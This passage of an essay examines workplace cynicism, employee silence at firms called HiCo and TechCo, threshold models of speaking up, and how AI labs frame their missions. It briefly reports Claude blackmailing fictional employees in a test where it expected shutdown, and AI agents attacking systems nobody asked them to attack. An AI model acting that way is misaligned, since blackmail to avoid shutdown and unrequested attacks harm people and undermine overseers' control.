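Thompson and Ackroyd had shown that employees' obedience does not prove belief. In *Working at a Cynical Distance*, Fleming and Spicer (2003) asked whether disbelief helps them. Management writers tend to treat cynicism as a defect to correct, while humanist critics see it as a way for employees to defend the self against the company. Fleming and Spicer were most interested in a third reading, in which cynics privately reject the culture but still perform its rituals, and so help to sustain it.

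Fleming and Spicer suggest that cynicism can keep employees compliant by making them feel independent. An agent on a Sunray fancy-dress day may think the whole thing idiotic. That thought reassures him that he is his own man, so he feels less need to stay away or complain, and he puts on the costume. His manager gets a full turnout and new recruits see everyone join in, whatever he privately thinks. They therefore argue that power may work through people's distance from a culture as well as through their attachment to it. This would also help to explain the role distancing at Tech, where engineers mocked the company and then stayed late for it.

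Willmott had made a similar argument in 1993, drawing on Kunda's fieldwork. In Fleming's later summary, cynics can go along with the culture because they do not believe in it. Willmott added that employees who doubt the sincerity of every belief have no basis for refusing anything.

In his 2006 paper, Fleming himself gave a reason to doubt this picture. He argued that cynicism may help shape who a person is, as well as protect who she already is. Someone who mocks the company with the same friends every week is practising being an opponent of management, and this can change what she is ready to do, so her jokes may have effects that appear only later.

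### What Willmott and Fleming thought later

Ten years after his article, Willmott complained that readers had noticed what he said about the appeal of strong cultures but missed his discussion of resistance. The article did say that attempts to impose values may produce opposition, or cynical and calculating compliance. He conceded that few people still believed managers could fully control a culture, and he noted that many companies Peters and Waterman had admired had since done badly. But he thought the basic idea had survived in talk of teamwork and learning.

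By then some management writers were proposing that employees should debate and choose their company's values. But Willmott argued that in a business that has to make a profit, the debate will usually end with values that suit the owners, and employees who disagree will mostly hide it or look for another job. He allowed for exceptions when other jobs are abundant or very scarce, because one side is then too weak to contest what the other wants. Engineers with several job offers may be in the stronger position.

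He also conceded that employees can support their employer's priorities without "false consciousness", the Marxist term for a mistaken view of one's own interests. A critic who claims that contented employees have been deceived therefore has to show how the deception happened.

In 2013 Fleming judged Willmott more favourably than Thompson and Ackroyd had. He found that employees question, resist or offend the culture throughout Willmott's article, usually just before someone silences them. He thought the argument needed these people, because suppressing dissent is sinister only if someone might feel it. He also thought that many firms had since replaced conformity with diversity and self-expression, that work had spread into evenings and even dreams, and that disaffected staff preferred leaving to arguing. He suspected that, since the banking crisis, hardly anyone, least of all managers,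 much minded whether employees identified with their firm.

That is too sweeping. Fleming himself acknowledged that the older kind of culture was still a powerful force in management, and a company that turns away applicants who doubt its mission evidently cares a good deal about whether they identify with it. Willmott still regarded the problem as current, and returned to it with Dennis Tourish in *Despotic Leadership and Ideological Manipulation at Theranos* (2023).

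### Could the cynicism argument be wrong?

One claim in Fleming and Spicer's argument is that employees who are cynical about the culture comply about as fully as those who believe in it. A researcher could test this by comparing how much work each group does beyond what is required and how often each refuses an instruction. If cynics regularly did the minimum while believers did far more, the claim would be false, and managers would be right to worry about cynicism.

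The other claim is that cynicism helps cause the compliance. This is harder to test because cynics may have more ordinary reasons to comply. Sunray's agents were on temporary contracts, and software tracked their calls. They had to answer the phone whatever they thought of the 3Fs, so their compliance is not evidence that feeling free made them comply. A researcher would need situations in which the two explanations predict different behavior.

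| Change at work | If cynicism keeps people compliant | If cynics comply because they need the job |
|---|---|---|
| Managers stop people joking about the culture | More refusals and resignations | Little change |
| Supervisors stop checking the work | Cynics work as hard as before | Cynics do less |
| Other jobs become easy to find | Most cynics stay | Cynics are among the first to leave |

Other factors would confound all of these comparisons. A ban on jokes might anger people who had no strong view of the culture before, and the engineers at Tech worked hard under loose supervision partly because they liked engineering. It would be more informative to follow two employees with the same doubts for two years, one who jokes about them and one who keeps quiet. If the joker is less likely to complain formally or refuse an order during that time, Fleming and Spicer are probably right. If she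 is more likely to do so, then joking was practice for objecting, as one would expect from Fleming's 2006 paper.

The argument can't be tested if every possible response counts as evidence of control, and Fleming and Sturdy come close to treating responses this way in their account of Sunray. They suggest that some agents' enjoyment may support the idea that fun distracts people from control, and they take other agents' resentment as a sign that those agents had noticed the distraction. This theory makes it hard to identify an agent who simply enjoyed herself in a tolerable job, because she would look the same as one whom the parties had distracted.

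Fleming raised a related worry about Willmott in 2013, asking how rejecting all beliefs could wear away a person's ability to refuse. One possible answer is that people usually refuse an order because of something they believe in, and someone who thinks all principles are a pose may not find one worth losing a job over. But this is a guess about psychology that needs evidence from people who had the chance to refuse.

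Scholars have also made the opposite mistake, counting office gossip, badly worn neckties and breaking wind in front of the boss as resistance once they had agreed to look for small acts of defiance. Fleming and Spicer complained in 2008 that their field, which had once seen no resistance, now saw it everywhere, and asked which kinds managers could not absorb. It was a good question, but they made it harder to answer by proposing to treat power and resistance as a single process of "struggle", in which the two are often indistinguishable.

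Both mistakes come from judging an act by the attitude behind it. Cheung and Shultz had joined Theranos as believers and still objected, whereas a cynic in the same laboratory could have discarded the awkward result without objecting. It is more useful to record what people refused to do, whom they told, and whether anything changed. By that measure, the clearest resistance at Sunray came from the mother who refused to go on the away day, although Fleming and Sturdy do not report whether she had to pay the $65.

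## Speaking up in firms that invite it: "HiCo" and "TechCo"

The mother at Sunray refused aloud, so the researchers could record it, but an unspoken objection leaves no record, and a manager may take the employee's silence for agreement. Managers who have asked their staff to speak up are especially likely to make this mistake, because they have reason to think that anyone with a doubt would have mentioned it. This matters at two technology firms that researchers have studied under the pseudonyms HiCo and TechCo. At HiCo, staff held back even suggestions that their managers would probably have welcomed. TechCo's staff argued with executives in front of the whole company, but the executives still made the decisions.

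### What people at HiCo kept to themselves

As Amy Edmondson (2018) recounts in *The Fearless Organization*, she and fellow management scholar James Detert interviewed more than 230 employees from every level, region and function of HiCo, a large multinational. They asked the employees to describe times when they had spoken up to a manager, or to anyone higher, and times when they had not. Everyone could readily recall keeping quiet about something they believed mattered.

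Some had withheld bad news or criticism, but others had withheld ideas for improving the work. A technician at an American plant had thought of a way to speed up production and told nobody. When the researchers asked why, he said, "I have kids in college." They expected him to tell them about someone who had lost a job for speaking up, but he had no such story and said everyone knew the company never fired anybody.

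Edmondson treats the technician's silence as irrational and explains it by comparing who gains from each choice. Speaking up takes effort, and any benefit goes mainly to the company or its customers, probably after a delay and possibly never. Keeping quiet protects the employee immediately and almost certainly. On those terms, his choice looks fairly sensible. He had no share in the gains from faster production, so even a tiny risk to a job he needed was a reason to say nothing.

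Speaking up also carries risks other than dismissal. *Empowered to Break the Silence*, a paper on employee silence, notes that people who speak up sometimes get worse performance appraisals and come across as hostile. A company that never fires anyone can still pass someone over for promotion, and the engineers at Ditto had good reason to think their managers ranked them on willingness.

The unanimity at HiCo is less striking than it sounds, because most people who have worked somewhere for several years can remember one occasion when they kept quiet. An earlier study of 40 employees in consulting, advertising and other industries, which Edmondson also describes, got the same unanimous answer. *Workplace suspicion, knowledge hiding, and silence behavior* gives a better indication of how common the problem was. It cites interviews at an American high-technology corporation, apparently HiCo,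 where about half the interviewees felt uncomfortable speaking up.

### Five unwritten rules

Detert and Edmondson noticed that interviewees often explained their silence by citing general rules about dealing with superiors rather than anything their own manager had done. They called these rules "implicit voice theories", meaning beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. The last column of the table gives hypothetical examples.

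| Unwritten rule | Reason interviewees gave | An objection it could silence |
|---|---|---|
| Don't criticise what the boss may have helped to create | Bosses are attached to their own work and may take offence | A test procedure misses faults, and the manager wrote it |
| Don't speak without solid data | A challenge needs proof, and a half-developed idea looks bad | A design seems likely to fail, but nobody has tested it |
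| Don't speak up when the boss's boss is present | The boss will feel undermined | A figure in a presentation to a director is wrong |
| Don't criticise the work in front of a group | The boss will lose face, so a private word is better | The schedule announced at a team meeting is too short |
| Expect speaking up to harm your career | Senior people resent being put on the spot | A project with powerful backers should stop |

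Most of these rules are good manners, and managers are usually grateful for a private warning before a meeting. The rules cause problems when several apply at once. Suppose an engineer notices during a presentation to a director that her manager has overstated a product's reliability. She can't correct him there, because the director and the rest of the team are listening. She could talk to him privately afterwards, but he produced the estimate himself, and she would need a week of testing to prove it wrong, by which time the director will have approved the launch.

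The rule about solid data is especially harmful in research, where people often begin to doubt an approach before anyone has evidence against it. Getting that evidence may require time and equipment that only the manager can authorise, and the engineer has to voice the doubt to ask for them. Edmondson describes a study that Enno Siemsen and colleagues conducted at several American companies, in which people shared what they knew more readily when they were confident of it. Psychological safety, a climate in which people can speak up without expecting punishment or embarrassment, helped the less confident to speak too.

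In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) reported four studies of the rules. The first drew on the HiCo interviews, and the second surveyed people elsewhere to see whether they held the same beliefs. Edmondson describes one test in which managers from many other companies read a fictional scene about an employee with an important correction for the boss. The managers were significantly more likely to offer the correction in the version where the boss was alone than in the one where the boss's own boss was in the room.

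In the third and fourth studies, Detert and Edmondson wrote questionnaire items for each of the five rules. People's scores helped to predict how often they kept quiet, even after the researchers controlled for personality, attitudes to the job and the working environment. According to a passage Ragan quotes in *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, staying silent doesn't always involve intense fear, and "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". A manager who promises not to punish anyone has therefore dealt with only part of the problem, because the engineer in the presentation may believe the promise and still think that interrupting would be rude.

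These results depend on self-reports. An employee who has just agreed that criticism harms careers may describe herself as quiet to be consistent, and managers reading a fictional scene may be braver or more timid than they would be at work. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (2012), Aaron Glassenberg ran another experiment with fictional scenes and found that the rules did not predict who would speak. He concluded that his scenes had measured willingness to help someone, so the result doesn't count heavily against the theory.

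### Whether a company can change the rules

Detert and Edmondson suggested that people learn the rules long before their first job, from parents, teachers and sports coaches. If so, a chief executive who invites objections is trying to change habits that are decades old. Glassenberg's thesis supports this view. Prompting people to feel angry or afraid hardly changed their belief in the rules, and in four organisations he found no sign that members of the same team held similar beliefs. He concluded that the workplace had little effect on these beliefs.

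In *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, a study of influences on silence, Knoll, Neves and colleagues found the opposite in a sample of 696 employees from 129 teams and 67 organisations. People in the same team tended to share the rules, and they held them less strongly where they thought their team manager was open to hearing from them. A favourable climate for speaking up in the organisation as a whole made no detectable difference, but the study covered few people in each organisation and could easily have missed an effect.

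The two findings are closer than they look, because managers' openness accounted for only about 4% of the variation in people's beliefs. Knoll and colleagues also surveyed everyone at a single point in time, so people's beliefs could also affect how open their managers seem to them. An employee who has never worried about authority may find most managers approachable. The safest reading is that people bring most of their caution with them and that their immediate manager can reduce it a little.

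In *Speaking up to higher-ups* (2010), Detert and Linda Treviño found that leaders at many levels, from supervisors to senior managers, affected whether people thought it worthwhile or safe to speak. They conducted 89 interviews at a high-technology multinational, in two manufacturing and two research units whose staff had given very different answers about speaking up in a company-wide survey. A sympathetic supervisor may therefore not be enough if employees have seen a vice-president humiliate someone.

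Detert has also argued, in an article published by the UVA Batten School, that workers censor themselves even where it might be safe to speak, but that some of the causes lie outside any one company. He mentions the decline of trade unions and the lack of a safety net for health care and retirement that doesn't depend on a particular employer. These would probably matter more to a technician with children in college than his manager's assurances would.

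### Open talk at TechCo

TechCo did much more than ask employees to speak up. The sociologist Catherine Turco spent ten months at this fast-growing company, which made social media marketing software and employed about 600 people, according to Admired Leadership's summary *The Conversational Firm*. She shadowed employees, sat in on hundreds of meetings and interviewed 76 people, MIT Sloan reports in *A look inside a "conversational firm"*. Her book, *The Conversational Firm* (2016), is more sympathetic than most earlier ethnographies of strong cultures.

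Executives at TechCo gave staff financial and strategic information that most companies keep among senior managers. Employees discussed it in meetings and on an internal wiki, where a junior salesperson could question an executive's plan and everyone could read the answer. Turco's main point is that a firm can separate the right to speak from the right to decide, as TechCo did by letting nearly everyone speak up while managers kept most decisions. The firm had set out to get rid of bureaucracy but kept parts of it, and employees who wanted a say did not always want the responsibility of deciding.

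Access to company information changed what employees could argue about. Someone who has seen the sales figures can challenge a forecast directly, so the rule about solid data should have less force. Executives also heard complaints that might otherwise have reached them late and softened by several layers of managers. And when an executive explains a decision in writing to 600 people, they can easily check later whether the reasons were good.

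People used the wiki surprisingly freely, given that anyone who criticised a plan there did so in front of their boss and their boss's boss, which would have broken two of HiCo's rules at once. Turco's explanation is partly that many of the staff were young and had grown up commenting on social media, so they expected the same freedom at work. TechCo may also have attracted outspoken people, and newcomers could see that people who criticised an executive kept their jobs.

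Turco could read every comment employees posted, but not the ones they thought about and left out. Sixty people can hold a lively debate while the other 540 stay silent. An employee may also speak up on some subjects but not others, happily attacking a pricing plan on the wiki but never mentioning that her manager is incompetent.

In a review of the book for an LSE blog, Michael Warren stressed the value of being seen to have a voice. Many people prefer losing an argument to never being asked, and a real answer is worth something to an employee even if the decision stands. But this benefit may not last. SIOP, the professional body for organisational psychologists, cites some evidence that people more often keep quiet because they think speaking up is pointless than because they are afraid. If TechCo's executives answered every objection politely but never changed a plan, staff would eventually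 realise that the debate made no difference. To judge how much influence staff had, we would need to know how often decisions changed after they objected.

### A hostile account of HubSpot

Turco does not name the company, but on circumstantial evidence it is very probably HubSpot. HubSpot sells marketing software and is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, close to the business school where Turco taught and where the company's two founders met as students. It grew fast and stayed private until October 2014. It had an internal wiki, published a long slide presentation about its culture, and told staff to use good judgement in place of detailed policies.

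Dan Lyons joined HubSpot's marketing department in 2013, at 52, after losing his job as a technology journalist at *Newsweek*. In *Disrupted* (2016) he describes a company where people were relentlessly cheerful, praised one another in a private jargon and brought a teddy bear to meetings to represent the customer. He compares it to a cult. When managers dismissed someone, they told colleagues in an upbeat email that the person had "graduated". Employees deciding whether to object need to know what happened to the last person who did, but the euphemism made it awkward to ask.

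Lyons is not a neutral witness. He was roughly twice the age of many of his colleagues, disliked the work and had a humorous book to sell. He had already written satire about Silicon Valley and went on to write for a television comedy about it. His book also covers the marketing department in much more detail than the engineers. But he had been an ordinary employee whom managers could ignore or reprimand, whereas Turco depended on the company for access and on its staff for interviews.

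Turco's and Lyons's accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Turco focused mostly on how staff argued about the business, and Lyons on how they were expected to feel about it. A company can let employees dispute strategy while making it embarrassing to say that the culture is silly or that a colleague was treated badly. Anyone who reads only the strategy debates at such a company will overestimate how freely people speak.

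One episode can be confirmed without relying on Lyons. In July 2015, before his book appeared, HubSpot announced that it had dismissed its chief marketing officer for breaking its code of conduct in connection with attempts to obtain a draft. Another executive resigned. Although the company was famous for openness, criticism that it could not answer on its own wiki had evidently alarmed at least one senior person there. But the board investigated and made the matter public, which a more secretive company might not have done.

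### How one speaker can bring out ten

The studies of HiCo and TechCo treat speaking up mainly as something each employee decides alone, but in practice people watch one another. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the consequences in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using the example of a crowd that may or may not riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

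Suppose ten engineers all doubt that a product is ready, and their manager asks at a review whether anyone has concerns. The first engineer has a threshold of 0 and will speak whatever the others do. The second has a threshold of 1 and will speak once one other person has. The third needs two others, the fourth needs three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first engineer speaks, which prompts the second, then the third, and the chain continues until the manager has heard all ten.

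If the second engineer's threshold rises from 1 to 2, perhaps because she is up for promotion, the first engineer still speaks. The second and third are both waiting for two people to have spoken, and only one has, so nobody else says anything. The next table shows what happens when a single threshold rises by one and the other nine stay the same.

| Threshold that changes | Average threshold | Engineers who speak |
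|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 10 |
| Tenth engineer, from 9 to 10 | 4.6 | 9 |
| Sixth engineer, from 5 to 6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Second engineer, from 1 to 2 | 4.6 | 1 |
| First engineer, from 0 to 1 | 4.6 | 0 |

The groups are almost equally willing to speak, and all ten engineers have the same doubt in every case. Yet one manager would conclude that the whole team opposes the launch, another that a single difficult person does, and another that everyone is content. In the fourth case, if a visitor from another department also raised a concern, the second and third engineers would have heard two people and would speak, and all the others would follow.

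The economist Timur Kuran explained where such thresholds might come from in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He studied preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. It goes beyond self-censorship, because the person misleads others about what she thinks instead of just withholding it. Kuran argued that people weigh the rewards of fitting in against the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. As more people dissent, the rewards shrink, and at some point the discomfort outweighs them. He used this to explain why the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who had privately wanted it.

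*The trouble with silence at work*, a researcher's interview with The Christian Science Monitor, gives a small example from a large high-technology company. Every week, staff prepared slides for a project meeting and gave rosy reports of their progress, but in private they complained bitterly about the time it took. The project manager privately called it the "Painfully Meaningless Meeting", but kept holding it to show his staff that he supported them and cared about the schedule. Everyone would have been glad to change the meeting, but because they all hid their frustration each week, each believed the others would not.

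A shared mission can raise a person's threshold for speaking up if all her friends at work believe in the company. It can also lower that threshold, as it seems to have done for Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz at Theranos.

### What the threshold model assumes

Granovetter's arithmetic works only if people can see how many others have spoken. HiCo's rule about raising criticism in private prevents this. If the first of the ten engineers goes to the manager alone, the other nine never hear about it. Even if three went separately, the manager could leave each one thinking that nobody else had a problem. A wiki like TechCo's makes objections easy to count, but it also lets everyone see when a controversial post has attracted no support.

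The model also gives every speaker equal weight, though a doubt from the most respected engineer may influence others as much as five from new recruits. It keeps thresholds fixed during the meeting, but a manager who thanks the first speaker will probably lower the others' thresholds, and one who snaps at him will raise them. The model also leaves out anyone who argues for the launch, though in a real review two confident supporters might silence people who were about to speak.

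The example also assumes that each of the ten engineers already had the doubt. If the first speaker gives a good argument, some of those who follow may have been persuaded during the meeting. The manager would hear the same ten objections, but they would be weaker evidence, because nine of them might rest on one person's analysis. An anonymous poll before the meeting would distinguish the two cases. It would also help with the more general problem that thresholds are invisible, so anyone can invent a set of them afterwards to fit whatever happened.

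Finally, the model assumes that nobody leaves the firm. If the second engineer, with her original threshold of 1, quietly takes a job elsewhere, the first still speaks, but the third needs to hear two people and hears only one, so stays silent. The departure of one doubter leaves the firm with one objection instead of ten. If she resigns publicly and gives her reasons, as some AI researchers did in 2026, her former colleagues can count her among those who have spoken, and the third engineer has heard enough people to join in.

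## How the AGI mission is worded and what the wording leaves out

The ten engineers in the threshold example doubted that a product was ready, but none of them thought the company should never have designed it. Someone at OpenAI or Anthropic may have either doubt. The second is harder to raise with a colleague because the standard account of why the company exists already includes an answer to it.

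### The mission as an argument

Anthropic's version is the easiest to follow. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company calls building a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. (OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, gives the aim as AGI that benefits all of humanity.) The reasoning has three steps:

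1. Powerful AI is coming, whoever builds it.
2. Careful developers do more good at the front of the field than behind it or outside it.
3. Careful developers must therefore keep pace with the fastest.

One of Anthropic's two main reasons for the second step is research. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing proof of the danger will probably have to come from experiments on them.

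The other reason is influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the employers they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those employers become much more interested in the practice. This is his own impression, and he has a stake in its being true.

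Keeping pace is expensive, so the argument extends to business. Anthropic's *Claude’s constitution*, which describes how its AI model Claude should behave, calls commercial success central to the mission because it allows research on frontier models and gives the company more influence on policy and industry norms. An employee who complains that managers care too much about revenue may be told that the mission depends on revenue.

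The conclusion also depends on two assumptions missing from the three steps. The first is that careful developers do more good by being at the front than they do harm by speeding everyone up. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The second is that powerful AI can be built safely. He believes it can, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The next table sorts some objections that an engineer might raise by what they dispute.

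| Objection | What she disputes | What should happen if she is right |
|---|---|---|
| This model needs another month of testing | Only the speed | The release waits |
| Our tests would miss a model that hides its aims | Only the methods | The company improves its tests |
| Outsiders should approve releases, not our managers | Only who decides | Evaluators or a regulator get a veto |
| Governments could stop everyone | That powerful AI is coming regardless | The company campaigns for a ban |
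| Rivals move fast because we do | That careful developers do more good at the front | The company drops back |
| Nobody can make such a system safe | That safe AI is possible | Everyone stops |
| We have no right to build it, even if others will | That the premises justify the conclusion | The company stops, whatever others do |

The last objection is unusual because someone can raise it while accepting every factual claim in the argument. Most people accept "someone else would do it anyway" as a justification in some cases and reject it in others. A thief can't excuse himself by saying that another thief would have taken the unlocked bicycle, but a doctor may reasonably work in a prison she disapproves of if her replacement would treat the prisoners worse.

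An engineer who raises one of the first three objections is serving the mission, and her colleagues can argue about the details. Raising one of the other four is awkward even if nobody forbids it, because it implies that her colleagues should be working differently or somewhere else. Willmott thought employees were only partly free if they could choose how to pursue a value but not ask whether to pursue it. Amodei writes that the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". This leaves open in principle whether to build it, but people who would answer no are unlikely to apply for a job at Anthropic.

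### Four moves in two essays

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays that the companies' chief executives published on their personal websites in the autumn of 2024. Sam Altman of OpenAI posted "The Intelligence Age", of about 1,000 words, on 23 September. He thought superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away (Morris, 2024; three thousand days is a little over eight years). Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" followed in October and was about ten times as long. Barkett thinks the essays share four rhetorical moves.

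| Move | Altman's essay | Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exemption: disowning the role of prophet, then prophesying | Concedes that this "will not be an entirely positive story", then turns to the tremendous upside | Dislikes leaders who sound like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then forecasts a doubled human lifespan |
| Teleological naturalisation: presenting AGI as the next stage of history | The Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages lead to the Intelligence Age | AI speeds up progress towards democracy, "where humanity was already headed" |
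| Qualified acknowledgment: admitting a problem, then absorbing it into the optimism | Jobs will change, but nobody now wishes to be a lamplighter | Experiments take time, but AI could still bring 50–100 years of biology in 5–10 |
| Implicit indispensability: making the firm necessary without presenting it as a business | Credits "we", meaning all humanity, with inventing AI | Mentions Anthropic only twice, and no competitors or investors |

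The second move turns the argument's first premise into a story. Altman sums up the technical history as "deep learning worked", which leaves out the people who chose to pursue the method and paid for it. A reader who disagrees with their choices therefore finds no decision in the account to object to. Barkett argues that the essays narrow what people can imagine in this way, because they don't mention other paces of development or other forms of governance, even to refute them.

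Barkett's evidence is uneven. The sentence he cites to show Altman exempting himself is a qualified acknowledgment, so only Amodei clearly makes the first move. Barkett also calls it Altman's single concession to risk, but heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reports Altman's warning that if computing power stays scarce, wars could break out and AI could become a tool for the rich. This warning still supports Barkett's broader point, since the remedy for that danger is to build more. The fourth move is the hardest to test, because Barkett treats Amodei's near-silence about Anthropic as promotion, and a critic could also call an essay promotional if it named the company on every page.

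Because rivals with such different leaders had reason to sound different, Barkett attributes the resemblance to the position the two firms share. A simpler explanation is that Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may have contributed, but doubts that they explain everything. He can't settle the matter with two essays and no comparison firm.

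He also states that his method shows how a text constructs meaning but not whether readers accept, resist or reinterpret it. This limit matters a great deal for normative control, which depends on how employees respond. The essays were for the general public, and an engineer at either company may have admired them, joked about them as Tech's engineers did about their company, or stopped reading halfway through. Amodei also addresses his staff directly in talks and memos, which have a different audience and purpose.

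### An essay about risk, and a change of mind

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (January 2026) turned to what could go wrong: AI systems that pursue their own aims, terrorists who use AI to build weapons, governments or companies that use it to seize power, mass unemployment and extreme inequality, and the side effects of very rapid change. He reported that Claude had blackmailed fictional employees in a test where it expected to be shut down. He also wrote openly about money, saying that AI is such a valuable prize that societies struggle to restrain it.

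Barkett's description, qualified acknowledgment, doesn't fit this essay well, because most of it is about the risks. Amodei also names the alternatives that were missing in 2024 and argues against them. He calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies holds back, authoritarian countries will continue, with no way he can see to persuade them to stop. The argument about authoritarian countries is an urgency narrative, in which delay gives power to dictators. He sees room for a slight slowdown if democracies deny their rivals advanced chips and spend the time gained on safety.

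Amodei keeps other rhetorical moves from 2024. He calls the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable", and thinks AI was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. He also distances himself from "doomerism", by which he means both believing that doom is certain and treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi objected that this label dismisses more worried people without answering them. The same post quotes another critic, Harlan Stewart, who accuses the AI industry of reversing the burden of proof. Stewart argues that companies should have to show that their project won't destroy the world, instead of asking critics to prove that it will.

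Amodei applied an uneven standard. He faulted pessimists for mistaking "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof that AI will seek power, but his own case that nobody can slow AI down was also mostly about incentives. He could point out, though, that American policymakers had largely rejected even modest limits.

Eight months later, in September, Amodei changed his position. "We must slow the pace", he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that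 time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

A change of mind like this suggests that Amodei holds his beliefs for good reasons, though it is unclear how inconvenient the new conclusion was for Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and a slowdown that binds everyone tends to suit whoever is ahead. But Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to employees', without waiting for its rivals. Karpf mainly asked whether the industry should police itself at all. He also rejected the first premise, writing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable.

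An Anthropic engineer who called for a substantial slowdown in January was contradicting the published view of her chief executive, Dario Amodei. By September, his view had changed to match hers. This shows that a leader can change the limits of the mission, so staff can't treat them as fixed. But Amodei did not change his position on whether to build. In November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". An engineer who found a way to enforce a pause would have answered only the first of these objections.

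She could still use the company's own words to criticize it, as DEC's engineers could with "Doing the right thing". In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which safety is unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. The company would then have to raise the alarm. Anthropic also warned that this scenario might look like the most optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so the evidence that ought to stop the work could arrive very late.

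### What researchers in labs and universities believe

There is less research on what AI developers think than commentary on their leaders' essays. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. They asked whether AI would take over AI research, and whether each generation of systems might then design a better one at an increasing pace. Seven participants worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Field alone developed the themes for the analysis, and the researchers used Claude to classify participants' positions on some questions.

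Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about how close it was. Most lab researchers saw a fairly clear path through step-by-step improvement, whereas university researchers more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Every participant from a frontier lab said the subject was regularly discussed at work, and participants said these conversations were encouraged. One said the leaders brought up their worries themselves and talked about them openly.

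Participants explained the divide in several ways. A former lab researcher said that people in the labs had first-hand experience and remembered the arguments against expecting rapid progress from two and four years earlier, which "just turned out to be false". Others said that "deep believers" often leave universities for the labs. Sceptics argued that labs answer to investors and may gain by exaggerating what they can do.

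University researchers also described pressure to conform. One professor said of academics that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A doctoral student said that anyone who raised these scenarios risked looking like a crackpot, and a lab researcher thought academics feared for their funding. Because university researchers may censor themselves in the opposite direction from lab staff, their views are a poor neutral standard for judging what lab staff believe.

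Selection also widens the gap from both sides. Suppose half of 100 university researchers expect AI research to be automated soon, and 30 of those 50 move to frontier labs. The share of university researchers who expect this falls from 50% to 29% (20 of 70), although nobody has changed their mind.

The sample is small and far from random. The researchers invited 182 people, and the one in seven who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. Ten came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. The divide also had exceptions, including a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work and a lab scientist who expected gradual change. The four former lab researchers had mixed views about the path ahead, but four is too few to show how leaving a lab affects beliefs.

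The interviews give good evidence that lab staff can talk about danger at work, but they are much less informative about objections that deny a premise. Field and colleagues asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments, and participants were split. One lab scientist feared that a fixed limit would ban progress that turned out to be harmless. But the standard questions didn't cover whether the companies should be building such systems at all, so nobody had to say whether colleagues would tolerate that discussion.

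### Seeing the evidence first

Lab staff may hold these beliefs because they see the evidence first. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and testing before it released GPT-4, and employees in that position can compare an unreleased model with the one the public is using. Amodei wrote in his January essay that he could feel the pace of progress from inside Anthropic. The people in AI with the best access to results are among those most convinced that progress is fast, as one would expect if they were right. At Theranos, by contrast, several people with access to the laboratory's results became the company's best-known doubters.

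Anthropic's staff had also checked their earlier expectations. *Core views on AI safety* lists several possible "walls" that in 2019 might have halted progress, including logical reasoning and the handling of images as well as text. By 2023 AI had got past some of these, and most of the staff had become more convinced that progress would continue. The company added that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development".

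In mathematics, for example, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard in the summer of 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The organisers already knew the answers to those problems, but by January 2026 AI models were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems, and later that year they solved some famous ones. Researchers who had expected rapid progress were right, and anyone outside the labs could see that.

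The example only partly supports the mission argument. Google DeepMind's model did about as well as OpenAI's at the Olympiad, which suggests that if one company dropped out, another would soon take its place. The result doesn't show what would happen if all of them slowed down together, because each may have been working faster to beat the other. One professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese companies mainly wanted to make money from applications and didn't think about AI taking over the world. That is one person's impression, and a company that only wants money can still build powerful AI. But the professor's account does show that the claim about authoritarian rivals needs evidence beyond the Olympiad result.

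Success at mathematics also does not show that careful developers do more good by leading the field, or that anyone can make powerful AI safe. Staff do have early evidence about safety, since they see the failed tests as well as the impressive ones. But most engineers know little more than a well-informed outsider about whether governments could enforce a limit, and their technical knowledge gives them no special authority on whether a company has the right to take such a risk for everyone else.

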